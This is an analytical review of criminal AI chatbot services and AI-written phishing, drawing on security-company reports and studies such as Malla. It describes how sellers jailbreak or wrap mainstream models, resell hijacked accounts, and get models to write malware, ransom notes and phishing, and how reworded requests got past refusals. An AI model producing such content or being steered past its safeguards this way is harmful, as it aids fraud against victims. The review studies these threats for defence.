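The advert's one technical detail is that it says the model is a "Mixture of Experts", divided into 128 sections, with only 16 used for each token. This design saves computing and is common in open-weight models, including Mixtral. The two numbers aren't enough to determine how large the model is or who trained it, and a seller could easily have copied them.

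Trellix could not verify any of this because outsiders can see only the chatbot's answers. A new model, an open-weight model with its refusals trained away, and a jailbroken mainstream model would all give answers to a criminal request that look much the same. The seller could settle much of the question by publishing the weights or training records, but has little commercial reason to. Trellix also could not tell whether DarkGPT was a fine-tuned model or a wrapper.

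Trellix is less careful elsewhere in the same survey, where it calls MessiahGPT "purpose-built" and "not a jailbreak prompt applied to an existing commercial model". The sellers of BlackhatGPT, Xanthorox and Kriminal made similar claims, but all three products turned out to be wrappers. MessiahGPT is probably either a wrapper or an altered open-weight model, but nobody has shown which.

### Products that only take the money

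TrendAI noticed in 2024 that fraudulent offers were increasing. Their sellers listed impressive abilities but showed no demonstration or other evidence. TrendAI's example was FraudGPT, whose advert even gave the size of its training data, a kind of detail that looks technical but is easy to invent.

A missing demonstration suggests that a product is fake but doesn't prove it, and TrendAI acknowledged that some of these products might be failed projects rather than scams. The best evidence of a fake is a report from a buyer who paid and got nothing, as several people said happened to them with FraudGPT.

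Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands of 2026 as "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram, where entry-level membership costs a few dozen dollars. Sellers can cheat customers fairly safely, because someone who has paid for help with crime is unlikely to go to the police. Some of the services do provide an uncensored chatbot, so Rapid7 advises against dismissing them all. Others may be real products but not chatbots. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that DevilGPT was mainly a collection of links to various AI tools.

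### The trade in mainstream accounts

Criminals can also buy direct access to mainstream models instead of a branded tool. Some sellers offer session cookies, small files that keep a browser logged in. Anyone who copies one can use the account without a password. Sellers also offer API keys, codes that let a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense.

The bot that buys hijacked Claude sessions pays more for those with more unused allowance. In Trellix's copy of its price list, the price of a session on the largest plan drops from $35 to $5 as the allowance runs out. The final buyers evidently want to use the model, since an account's old files would be worth the same with or without any allowance left.

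Trellix also found people reselling access to Claude and GPT-5.6 on another forum, with a referral scheme for suppliers of cookies. Some of the API keys on the market come from badly secured software. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that thieves were taking keys from open-source AI tools, leaving the keys' owners to pay for the usage.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described better-organised groups that registered accounts automatically, exploited free trials and pooled many accounts behind a single connection. If one account in a pool is banned, the others keep working. Google also described a China-linked espionage group that had gathered tools for combining Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

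All this suggests that criminals value mainstream models more than the criminal brands, and the forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues studied support this. Talk of specially made criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, largely replaced by talk of jailbreaking mainstream models. Forum users also actively trade mainstream accounts, partly because they keep reaching their usage limits and want cheap premium access.

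Some of the demand has other explanations, though. Rapid7 notes that a company's AI account may contain source code, contracts and customer data, which a thief could want more than the model. Other buyers may want a discount. Google found that some of the tools that thieves take keys from are popular with people trying to get round national censorship, so not everyone who uses relays is a criminal.

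Fake resellers are probably part of this trade too, but there is little evidence. Sophos found two sellers offering cheap access to several mainstream models. Both were new to the forums, yet other users quickly endorsed them. The offers may have been good deals, or the endorsements may have come from accomplices. Sophos did not check whether the access worked.

A dishonest reseller could disappear with the money, or he could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. The customer would have as much trouble identifying the model as researchers have with the criminal chatbots. Trellix reports only what the seller claims, so the service that says it undercuts official prices by 65% might be using stolen keys, abusing free trials or substituting a cheaper model.

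### Limits on capability and the risk of being cut off

The backend model limits how good a wrapper's answers can be. Sellers can add tools, as Kriminal's operators do with live web search, but those operators rent the search from another company too. A wrapper may also do less than its backend can. Sancho and colleagues suspected that Xanthorox lacked working internet access because visits to malicious websites might have attracted Google's attention.

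The provider can also cut off a seller's access. Google disabled all the accounts and projects that it had linked to Xanthorox, but Rapid7's survey four months later still included the brand and reproduced its price list. A seller who loses access can open new accounts or switch to another model. KawaiiGPT already uses three models, from DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because it depends on about a dozen companies, each of which sees only its own part of the business. This is true of the payment processor, which sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what it paid for. But xAI receives the requests themselves, and if it cut Kriminal off, the service would lose its main model until the operators found a replacement. Stolen accounts are harder for a provider to deal with, because the requests come from a real customer's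 account and blocking it also locks out that customer.

Nobody can cut off a downloaded model. Trellix considers this the most important feature of the first version of APEX AI, which the seller offered as software for buyers to run themselves. No AI company would see the buyers' requests or be able to ban them, and the software would keep working if the seller vanished. Trellix did not confirm that the software runs this way. Its apparent successor is a monthly subscription, which would make customers dependent on the seller again.

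Hughes and colleagues found that forum users told one another that downloaded models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. A downloaded copy also doesn't change after release, although its owner can replace it when a better one comes out.

Criminals also don't need a specialist seller to get an uncensored model. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that such models are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but say none is as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. They may be overrating Xanthorox. Sancho and colleagues had inferred from the chatbot's answers that it ran on Gemini Pro 1.0, which Google released in December 2023. If so, customers paying $300 a month may have been getting a weaker model than the best open-weight ones, which were less than a year behind closed models and free to download.

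## How well did the services perform when researchers tested them?

If most criminal chatbots pass requests to somebody else's model, they should write about as well as that model does. An analyst at the security company Trustwave made an early check of this in 2023. The analyst had no access to WormGPT, so they took published samples of its output from the sellers' pictures and demonstration video, along with the fraud email that SlashNext had obtained, and asked ChatGPT to produce the same content. LevelBlue, which later bought Trustwave, still publishes the results.

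ChatGPT refused a direct request for the email but wrote one after the analyst reworded it. Its email was more polite than WormGPT's and needed several rounds of shortening. ChatGPT also turned down outright requests for malware, but it wrote a script that met every requirement in one of WormGPT's malware samples. The analyst found "not much difference" between the two chatbots on these samples.

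This evidence is weak because it covers only a handful of samples, the analyst does not mention running any of the code, and the sellers' pictures could have been fakes, as the analyst admitted. But any bias probably favours WormGPT, because a seller presumably advertises with his best work. ChatGPT still came close to matching that work.

### The Malla study

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further and bought the products. Their Indiana University study, *Malla*, is the source of the count of 212 services running on eight backends. "Malla" is their word for a malicious application built on a language model. They collected their data in 2023, so the results are dated, but nobody has since published such a broad test of what these chatbots write.

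Only 14 of the 212 were commercial services, so the total isn't evidence of a large criminal industry. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can create and share a chatbot. To find the commercial services, the team searched nine underground markets and forums and collected 13,353 listings. They used GPT-4 to pick out the likely ones and checked those by hand, which left 25 adverts.

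To select the projects, the researchers started with 571 chatbots whose descriptions looked suspicious and sent them malicious requests, three times each. They kept the 198 that gave at least one usable answer, so the average scores for these projects overstate how well the suspicious chatbots performed as a whole.

The team asked each commercial seller for a free sample and paid only if they didn't get one. They got two free samples and paid for ten other services, three of which they never received. Those three were WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, whose websites had promised automatic access after payment. The test therefore doesn't cover WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most famous brands of 2023. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the team asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

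Four of the eight backend models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the older Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and two from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k). The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 projects.

The team could often find the backend's name in a product's source code, web traffic or hosting page. The backends of DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were harder to identify, so the team trained a program on 15,114 answers from six candidate models and used it to determine which model had written each service's answers. In trials, about 87% of its attributions were correct. It could choose only among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled a service that ran on any other model. However, its results for the three services matched clues in their traffic and descriptions.

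Some of the products contained very little. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed requests to an older OpenAI model without a jailbreak, because such models seldom refused. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were just jailbreak prompts, sold for ten Hack Forums tokens.

### How the team scored the answers

Lin and colleagues took their 31 test requests from the sellers' screenshots. Twenty-one were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages. The researchers submitted each request to each service three times, for a total of about 63 programs, 15 emails and 15 web pages per service.

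To pass, each answer first had to be in the right format, which ruled out refusals and lectures. Code then had to compile, meaning standard software could turn it into a runnable program without errors, and a web page had to open properly in a browser. An email had to score 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog Index, which uses sentence length and long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

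Last, the team tested whether the output evaded detection. They checked code and web pages with VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and emails with a spam filter called OOPSpam. The table gives the percentage of all answers that passed each test, counting refusals as failures in every column.

| Service | Backend model | Code compiled | Code also undetected | Email readable | Email also passed filter | Page worked | Page also undetected |
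|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 67 | 67 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | 65 | 63 | 87 | 13 | 33 | 33 |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | 57 | 52 | 93 | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | 52 | 52 | 100 | 67 | 13 | 13 |
| CodeGPT | Jailbreak text only | 29 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21 | 21 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
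| MakerGPT | Jailbreak text only | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |

No service did well at everything. EscapeGPT was the best at code and web pages, but only a quarter of its emails were readable and got past the spam filter. WolfGPT wrote the most successful emails, partly because they averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services. The shorter emails contained fewer suspicious words for the filter to detect.

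Three services used GPT-3.5, yet their scores for working code were 67%, 22% and 5%. Much of the difference came from how often they produced any code. EscapeGPT did so in 78% of its answers and XXXGPT in only 14%. A wrapper can evidently perform much worse than the model behind it, probably because some jailbreaks work less reliably than others. A higher price didn't mean better quality either. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, beat BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, in every column but the last, where they tied.

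The projects on Poe and FlowGPT performed like the weaker commercial services. On average, 26% of the code from Poe and 30% from FlowGPT compiled, and about a fifth of the emails were readable. The projects refused around half the requests for phishing pages, citing ethical concerns.

### Did the brands add anything in 2023?

Lin and colleagues also directly tested the two open-weight models, which criminals could have used for free. FreedomGPT, a service built on one of them, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, seems to have offered paying customers little beyond convenience. It produced working code 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the model itself. Their email scores were identical, and neither produced a working web page.

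Pygmalion-13B's code compiled 47% of the time, a higher rate than five of the nine services achieved. All its emails were readable, but none got past the spam filter, and it could not produce a working web page.

The team then tried 96 publicly available jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and compared the resulting code with the services' code. On average, the services' code was slightly more similar to the jailbreak code than to code from rival services. One pair of programs was identical apart from the comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. Because the comparison measured similarity rather than quality, it can't show how many customers would have done equally well with a free jailbreak. But it does support the Trustwave analyst's suspicion with far more samples.

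The supply of free alternatives has grown since. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models, some with over a million downloads. Sellers now have to compete with all of these models, although many of the downloads are for purposes unrelated to hacking, such as erotic role-play.

### From working output to a working attack

Lin and colleagues say their scores measure the quality of the output, not the harm it could do. A program can compile and still do nothing useful, so two security professionals spent four days examining 30 programs and 30 web pages that had passed every check. Four programs and three pages were harmless. The rest contained malicious functions, such as deleting files or stealing cookies from a browser.

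The services did much worse when they had to exploit a particular target. The team installed a version of VICIdial, a call-centre program with two known vulnerabilities, and asked the services for exploits for both. The nine services produced 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it.

Some of the code did work on an easier target. The team tried 39 programs, including 17 written for a third vulnerability, on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program that people use for practice. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which were among the worst services at producing code that compiled. With so few successes, that pattern may be luck, but it is a good reason not to treat the table as a ranking of how dangerous the services were.

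To test the phishing, the team recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each participant judged nine emails and nine web pages, a mixture of genuine ones, phishing from the chatbots and criminals' phishing from before GPT-3.5. The chatbots' phishing was less convincing than the criminals' own. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of the older ones, and 73% of the chatbots' phishing web pages, compared with 58% of the older ones.

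The difference for emails is of borderline statistical significance, while the one for web pages is less likely to be due to chance. Participants also often mistook genuine material for phishing. They called 93 of 250 genuine emails phishing, or 37% (the paper misprints this as 39.2%), and 45% of the genuine web pages.

About three quarters of the chatbots' emails pressed the reader to do something urgently, such as verify an account or transfer money, compared with 30% of the older phishing emails. Most of the other older emails tried to get the reader to reply or open an attachment. But all the chatbot emails came from five requests in sellers' adverts, and a more skilful user might have asked for something subtler. A security company had chosen the older emails to publish, so they may have been better than average. The team also left out sender addresses and links, which people often use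 to spot a fake.

Lin and colleagues also looked for their samples in real attacks and found none, but criminals could have been using all nine services daily without leaving a match. The researchers searched VirusTotal's records by digital fingerprint, which changes if even one character of a file changes, and a chatbot rarely writes exactly the same program twice. For emails, they had only 71 real examples to compare.

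### What one seller earned

Lin and colleagues report that WormGPT took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They counted 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used.

The total appears to be wrong. The addresses received 0.241 bitcoin, which the paper lists as worth $26,783, and 2.41 ether, which it lists as worth $1,542. Those values imply prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether, but throughout the period bitcoin cost no more than about $30,000 and ether at least $1,500. The two dollar figures are close to the prices of a single bitcoin and a single ether in the autumn of 2023, so the team seems to have added up those prices instead of the value of the payments. At those prices, the payments were worth about $10,200.

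Even that may overstate the original WormGPT's income from these addresses, because payments continued for about five weeks after its sellers announced that it had closed. Some customers may have paid an imitator or a seller who had nothing left to deliver, and one of the payments may have been the researchers' own. But the sellers could also have had other addresses that the team didn't find.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the chatbots are cheaper than ordinary malware, because the most expensive one cost $199 a month and a worm on the forums cost $399. But the products are hardly comparable, since the worm is a finished program and even the best chatbot's code failed to compile a third of the time.

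### Later tests of individual products

By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. OpenAI had retired the models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT that January, and the websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT had gone offline. The scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot on sale in 2026 would perform, because it can use a far better model. Later testers have examined newer products, but most have described a few answers without scoring them.

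Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox to write two substantial programs. One was to run concealed code on Windows, and the other was to scramble JavaScript, a language used in web pages, so that people can't easily read it. Both programs did what the researchers asked and came with clear comments and instructions for use. The researchers thought the first could be used as it was or as the basis for a larger project, but they don't describe testing either one against a protected computer.

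The researchers also write that commercial chatbots refuse to produce such code, but they report no side-by-side trial. The claim is doubtful for at least one of the tasks, scrambling JavaScript, because legitimate companies do this to stop competitors from copying their code.

Xanthorox was much worse at finding information. It had no information on fairly recent vulnerabilities and could not help plan attacks that used them, which would be expected if it ran on a 2023 model without internet access. It could not supply stolen card numbers or passwords, but it would write a program to sort the data that two well-known password stealers collect. Sancho and colleagues found no sign of extra training on hacking. The seller seemed only to have removed the refusals and added a flirtatious female personality, which the reviewers found annoying.

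Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT in late 2025. It asked WormGPT 4 for a script to lock every PDF file on a Windows computer and got one immediately, with adjustable settings and an option to send stolen data to the attacker. The chatbot also wrote a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled.

KawaiiGPT took less than five minutes to set up. It wrote a ransom note, a fake bank email, a script for stealing saved emails and another for moving from one computer to the next inside a network. The bank email had the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information", the kind of message that made participants in the Malla study suspicious. The network script is similar to ones system administrators use every day. It logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a working login.

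Unit 42 calls several of these scripts functional but rudimentary, and gives no score or comparison with a mainstream model. It still makes the much bolder claim that KawaiiGPT's ransom note allows novices "to deploy a complete ransomware operation", leaving them to concentrate on breaking into the victim's system. But a novice could have copied a ransom note from an old attack, and breaking in is most of the work.

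The evidence on Luciferus is even more limited. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* says that the lack of guardrails in such a service lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. In the test behind this claim, which Markovic describes, Sophos used the cheapest plan and made a single request, for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. Luciferus replied with source code and an explanation in Russian.

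Because Sophos did not run the code, the test confirms only that Luciferus exists and will answer an openly malicious request. The seller says the chatbot runs on his own model, with 120 billion parameters (another word for weights). Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the chatbot was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

All of these later testers work for companies that sell security products, but academics can oversell their results too. The Malla paper's introduction says some services "excel" at malicious code, and the paper reports only much later that every exploit against VICIdial failed.

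### Services that were not worth testing

The security company Forescout ran a more systematic test between February and April 2025, focusing on software vulnerabilities. It collected 23 underground chatbots but could properly test only 11. Seven of the others were Telegram bots that their owners seemed to have abandoned, although some had offered lifetime access for as much as $300. FraudGPT's seller refused to give a demonstration, and another seller never replied. The sellers of the last three would only run a single request themselves and pass on some or all of the answer.

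Even the bots that worked could be frustrating to use. Two of them treated every message as a new conversation, so a user could not ask them to correct their mistakes. DarkGPT refused a task on ethical grounds, probably because a mainstream model was producing its answers. Mainstream models did best overall, but Forescout did not pay for premium versions of the underground products, so its results may understate what paying customers got.

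When Forescout repeated the exercise in 2026, it found no new underground chatbot convincing enough to include. It considered Xanthorox but found no reviews of it, and the seller said he no longer needed any. He recommended a coding plan at $8,000 a year and offered a one-month trial for $2,800.

The seller cited a remote-control program that one of his customers had supposedly made with Xanthorox as proof of its quality. Forescout suspected that the seller and this customer were the same person, because they wrote in the same style and the customer's demonstration video showed a name very close to the seller's pseudonym. The seller also conceded that it was unrealistic to expect Xanthorox to outperform the leading AI companies' models. Forescout decided not to buy Xanthorox.

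## Does AI make phishing messages and fake login pages more effective?

The best test of a phishing message is to send it to people and count who clicks, and several research teams have done this with AI-written emails. The models they name are mainstream or open-weight, so the results measure what AI in general can add but provide little evidence about any particular chatbot sold to criminals. There is much less evidence on fake login pages, and most of it consists of examples found by security companies.

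Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes how criminals used to have to choose between two kinds of phishing. They could send the same message to huge numbers of people with little effort, though few would fall for it, or they could research one person and write about that person's work or interests. The second method, called spear phishing, works much better but takes time for every target. AI could get more people to click, or it could make tailored emails quick enough to write in bulk. Either change would produce more victims, so the two are easy to confuse.

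### Trials with real recipients

GPT-4 wrote less effective phishing emails than people did in an early trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. For a generic phishing email, the figure was 19% to 28%.

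About a year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect marketing emails and divided them into four groups of about 25. An AI tool that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got clicks from 54% of its group, the same rate as human experts. The rate was 56% when a person checked and lightly edited the AI's work, and 12% for a generic email.

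The groups were so small that the trial could have missed a 20-point difference between the AI and the experts in either direction. The comparison was also uneven because the AI tailored each email to one person's projects and colleagues, while the experts sent their whole group the same email about research jobs. The trial is better evidence that relevant emails are more effective than a generic one, whoever writes them.

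Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested the wording more directly on 9,129 employees of a large public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in apparent sender, subject and urgency. Overall, GPT-4's emails were about as effective as the professional's. They did better when the subject was glasses for a coming solar eclipse and about the same when the email seemed to come from the recipient's boss. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports that in one experiment about 10% of recipients entered their login details after getting an AI-written email.

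The most informative trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Small open-weight models, running on the team's own hardware, used public information about 3,310 of them to write each one an individual email. A senior researcher did the same by hand for another 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person.

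The researcher's emails did far better than the others, with clicks from 24.2% of recipients. The tailored AI emails got 330 clicks from 3,177 deliveries, or 10.4%. (The paper gives 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent.) The AI's generic email had a click rate of 3.7% and the human's had 4.1%, so AI authorship gave no visible advantage when the emails weren't tailored. But the two generic emails also had different subjects, since the AI's was a survey invitation and the human's was a password reset much like ones the staff had seen in earlier training.

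Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Most people who got a generic email had no public information online, so the team could not have sent them a tailored one. Among people who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI-written email and 5% on the generic human-written one. On that fairer comparison, tailoring raised the click rate to roughly 1.5 to 2 times the generic rate. Only about 300 such people received each generic email, so these figures are imprecise.

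Having more information about a target didn't make the AI's phishing messages more effective. People with the most material online clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with over 12% for the rest. The models tended to lose specific details when they paraphrased long profiles, but people with a large online presence may also be warier.

The staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. The team also used much weaker models than the mainstream ones a criminal could pay for. But it exempted its emails from the spam filter, so the trial measures what happens once an email arrives.

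Click rates from different trials are hard to compare. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) reported rates above 30% for AI-written emails, particularly at smaller companies, according to Czybik and colleagues. That is about eight times the rate for the generic AI email at the German university. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective.

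Heiding and Lermen also asked six mainstream models for scam messages aimed at older people. Four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request. Guardrails are weak here partly because a good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, as Heiding and colleagues point out. Criminal chatbots offered no obvious advantage in 2023, when people in the Malla study found the chatbots' phishing easier to spot than phishing written by criminals.

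### How a small trial became an industry statistic

In its 2025 report on digital threats, Microsoft gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts. Microsoft also says AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, according to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*. All three numbers match those from Heiding's trial of 101 people and almost certainly came from it.

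Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) overstates the rise in click rate from 12% to 54% as a 450% increase. The higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, which is a 350% increase, the figure that Heiding and colleagues give. In June 2026, KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) repeated the 54% and 12% as "industry data". KnowBe4, which sells security training, left out that human experts also got 54%.

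### Better emails or cheaper ones?

Phishing has often paid poorly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the 2024 paper, cite an earlier simulation in which only people with a strong appetite for risk would take it up. Their estimate that AI raises profits up to 50 times depends almost entirely on saving labour. In their middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff of $136, and the average AI email brings in about $1.72, compared with about $1.73 for the average expert email. The profits differ because they assume the AI email takes one minute of work and the expert's takes 30.

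That is unfair to the experts, who wrote one email for the whole group. Their 30 minutes comes to 72 seconds per person when divided among 25 people, which would remove most of the AI's advantage in a group that small. The advantage would return with thousands of targets who had little in common, because no single email would suit them all. But the criminal would first have to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would cost about $16,000. They calculate that it would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to break even, depending on how many clicks lead to money. They took those conversion rates from legitimate online sales because they found no credible figures for phishing.

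The German trial gives a more direct comparison, because the human tailored every email. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 29 cents per click. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, seven minutes of human work per email costs 64 cents, or about $2.64 per click. The AI emails drew clicks less than half as often as the researcher's, but by this estimate each click cost about one-ninth as much.

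Lowering the cost of phishing emails can produce more victims even if the emails are no more convincing. Suppose a gang has $1,200 to spend on tailored emails, which cost 60 cents each by hand or 3 cents with AI, and 10% of the people who receive an email click its link in either case. The other two rates are rounded from Bethany and colleagues' paper. About 5% of phishing attempts got past the filters at their university, and they cite a study in which at least 7% of visitors to phishing pages entered their login details. The expected number of victims is the number of emails sent, multiplied by the share that gets past the filters, the click rate and the share of visitors who enter their login details.

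| Scenario | Emails sent | Get through | Clicks | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Written by AI, same filtering | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 14 |
| Written by AI, filters pass only 1% of the extra emails | 40,000 | 480 | 48 | 3.4 |

The AI makes emails 20 times cheaper, so the gang gets 20 times as many victims. If the filters catch more of the additional 38,000 emails, the gang gets less than five times as many. Doubling the click rate on the handwritten emails would give only 1.4 victims, so the cheaper emails still produce more. The example assumes that the gang can find 40,000 suitable targets and has time to exploit every account it steals. It also leaves out the cost of sending, which doesn't fall when the text gets cheaper.

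AI saves mass phishers very little, because a criminal who sends one text to a million people already spends almost nothing per recipient on writing it. Digital Today reports that Microsoft counted about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026.

It is unclear how well filters cope with the extra emails. In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed it to. Teesside University describes a test of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, in which Yahoo blocked 90%, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam.

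AI can also help filter out phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so Claude's true false-alarm rate could still be above 10%, which would be too high for a real inbox.

### How much phishing does AI write?

The most careful estimate comes from a study by the security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, which examined unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that by April 2025 AI was generating 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise attempts. Spam includes a lot of ordinary junk mail, so the 51% figure is not the share of phishing that AI writes.

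Emails seldom show who or what wrote them, so the team ran its detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people almost certainly wrote nearly all of them. Any that the detectors flagged were probably false alarms. If a detector flagged 5% of the old emails and 19% of the new ones, for example, AI would be the obvious explanation for the increase of about 14 percentage points.

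This deals with the worst problem, but some uncertainty remains. People's own writing may have changed since 2022, partly because they read so much AI text. The number of AI emails that detectors miss is also harder to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks whose authorship is known. And a detector can't reliably distinguish an email that AI composed from one that a criminal wrote and asked AI to correct.

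Criminals seem to want AI in large part to correct their writing. The AI emails in the study were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded copies of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which version worked best. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

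The trials may understate how much AI helps, because their human writers were security experts or a communications professional. A criminal with poor English has much more to gain. Translation could help even more by letting criminals target people whose language they don't speak, but Heiding's and Bethany's trials didn't measure it. Sophos found people on criminal forums saying that AI helped them overcome language barriers and keep their stories consistent. But in June 2026, Sophos thought only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their toolkits.

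That is hard to reconcile with KnowBe4's claim, made the same month, that 86% of recent phishing attacks involved "some level of AI assistance". KnowBe4 doesn't explain how it decided which attacks to count. The category could include an email with one AI-corrected sentence, or a human-written email linking to a page with some AI-written code. The figure isn't comparable with Barracuda's 14%, and it doesn't show that AI made any of the attacks more successful.

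Criminals sometimes leave evidence of AI use in their messages. KnowBe4 found an extortion email that still contained the chatbot's introductory line about having formatted the message and divided it into sections. Such a line is strong evidence that AI helped write that email, but more careful criminals delete these lines, so counting them would greatly underestimate AI use. Style can also suggest AI use. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes a phishing campaign from August 2025 in which Microsoft's AI tool classified the code as written by a language model, partly because the names in it were overly descriptive. Sublime Security also quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as AI text becomes more like human writing.

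### Fake login pages

KnowBe4 found several fake login pages on no-code platforms, which let people build websites or apps without programming. One of them, made with the AI app builder Base44, copied the Microsoft 365 sign-in page. KnowBe4 says the attacker needed only a written request and a free account. Pages on two other platforms imitated a Meta help centre and Microsoft's file-sharing service SharePoint. KnowBe4 presents all three examples as part of its findings on AI phishing, but people can also use no-code platforms without AI, by arranging ready-made parts.

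The evidence of AI use is stronger for a fake Google Cloud billing page. Its code was full of comments explaining in detail what each part of the attack was for. Chatbots often write such comments, but it would be odd for a criminal to. The security company Netcraft had noticed similar carelessness two years earlier. Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024) gives Netcraft's account of scam websites whose text warned visitors about the same fraud the sites were committing. Netcraft thought the criminals missed the mistake because they couldn't read the language.

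These examples show that criminals use AI to make phishing pages, but not how often. KnowBe4 gives no total, and Netcraft mentions only "numerous" websites. Neither reports how many visitors handed over their passwords, so it is unclear whether AI-built pages fool more people than ordinary ones. Phishing kits already copied login pages closely, so AI probably helps more by producing pages quickly or in languages that the kits don't cover.

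Speed could matter, because phishing pages don't last long. Bethany and colleagues cite research that found the average campaign lasted 21 hours. It also found that a small number of campaigns accounted for most of the victims, which suggests that running an operation well matters more than having many pages.

A generated page is only one part of that operation. The criminal also needs a list of targets, a way to get messages into their inboxes, and a web address that won't make visitors suspicious. Some builders also host the page, but they can remove it. Many accounts require a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, so a stolen password may be useless on its own. Someone then has to get into the account before the owner notices and turn the access into money.

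Established services provide much more of this. Tycoon2FA, which Microsoft links to a group it calls Storm-1747, was a subscription platform that gave even beginners a working phishing system. It sent tens of millions of phishing emails and was designed to get past two-factor authentication as well. Rapid7 argues in its survey of the criminal market that the value of the more expensive AI products also depends partly on how well they connect to phishing kits and other criminal tools.

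Chatbots might eventually replace phishing kits. Heiding and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Begou and colleagues that explored whether ChatGPT could produce a complete kit, from copying the website to collecting passwords. But producing the software once is easier than keeping a phishing service running while security companies and the police try to shut it down.

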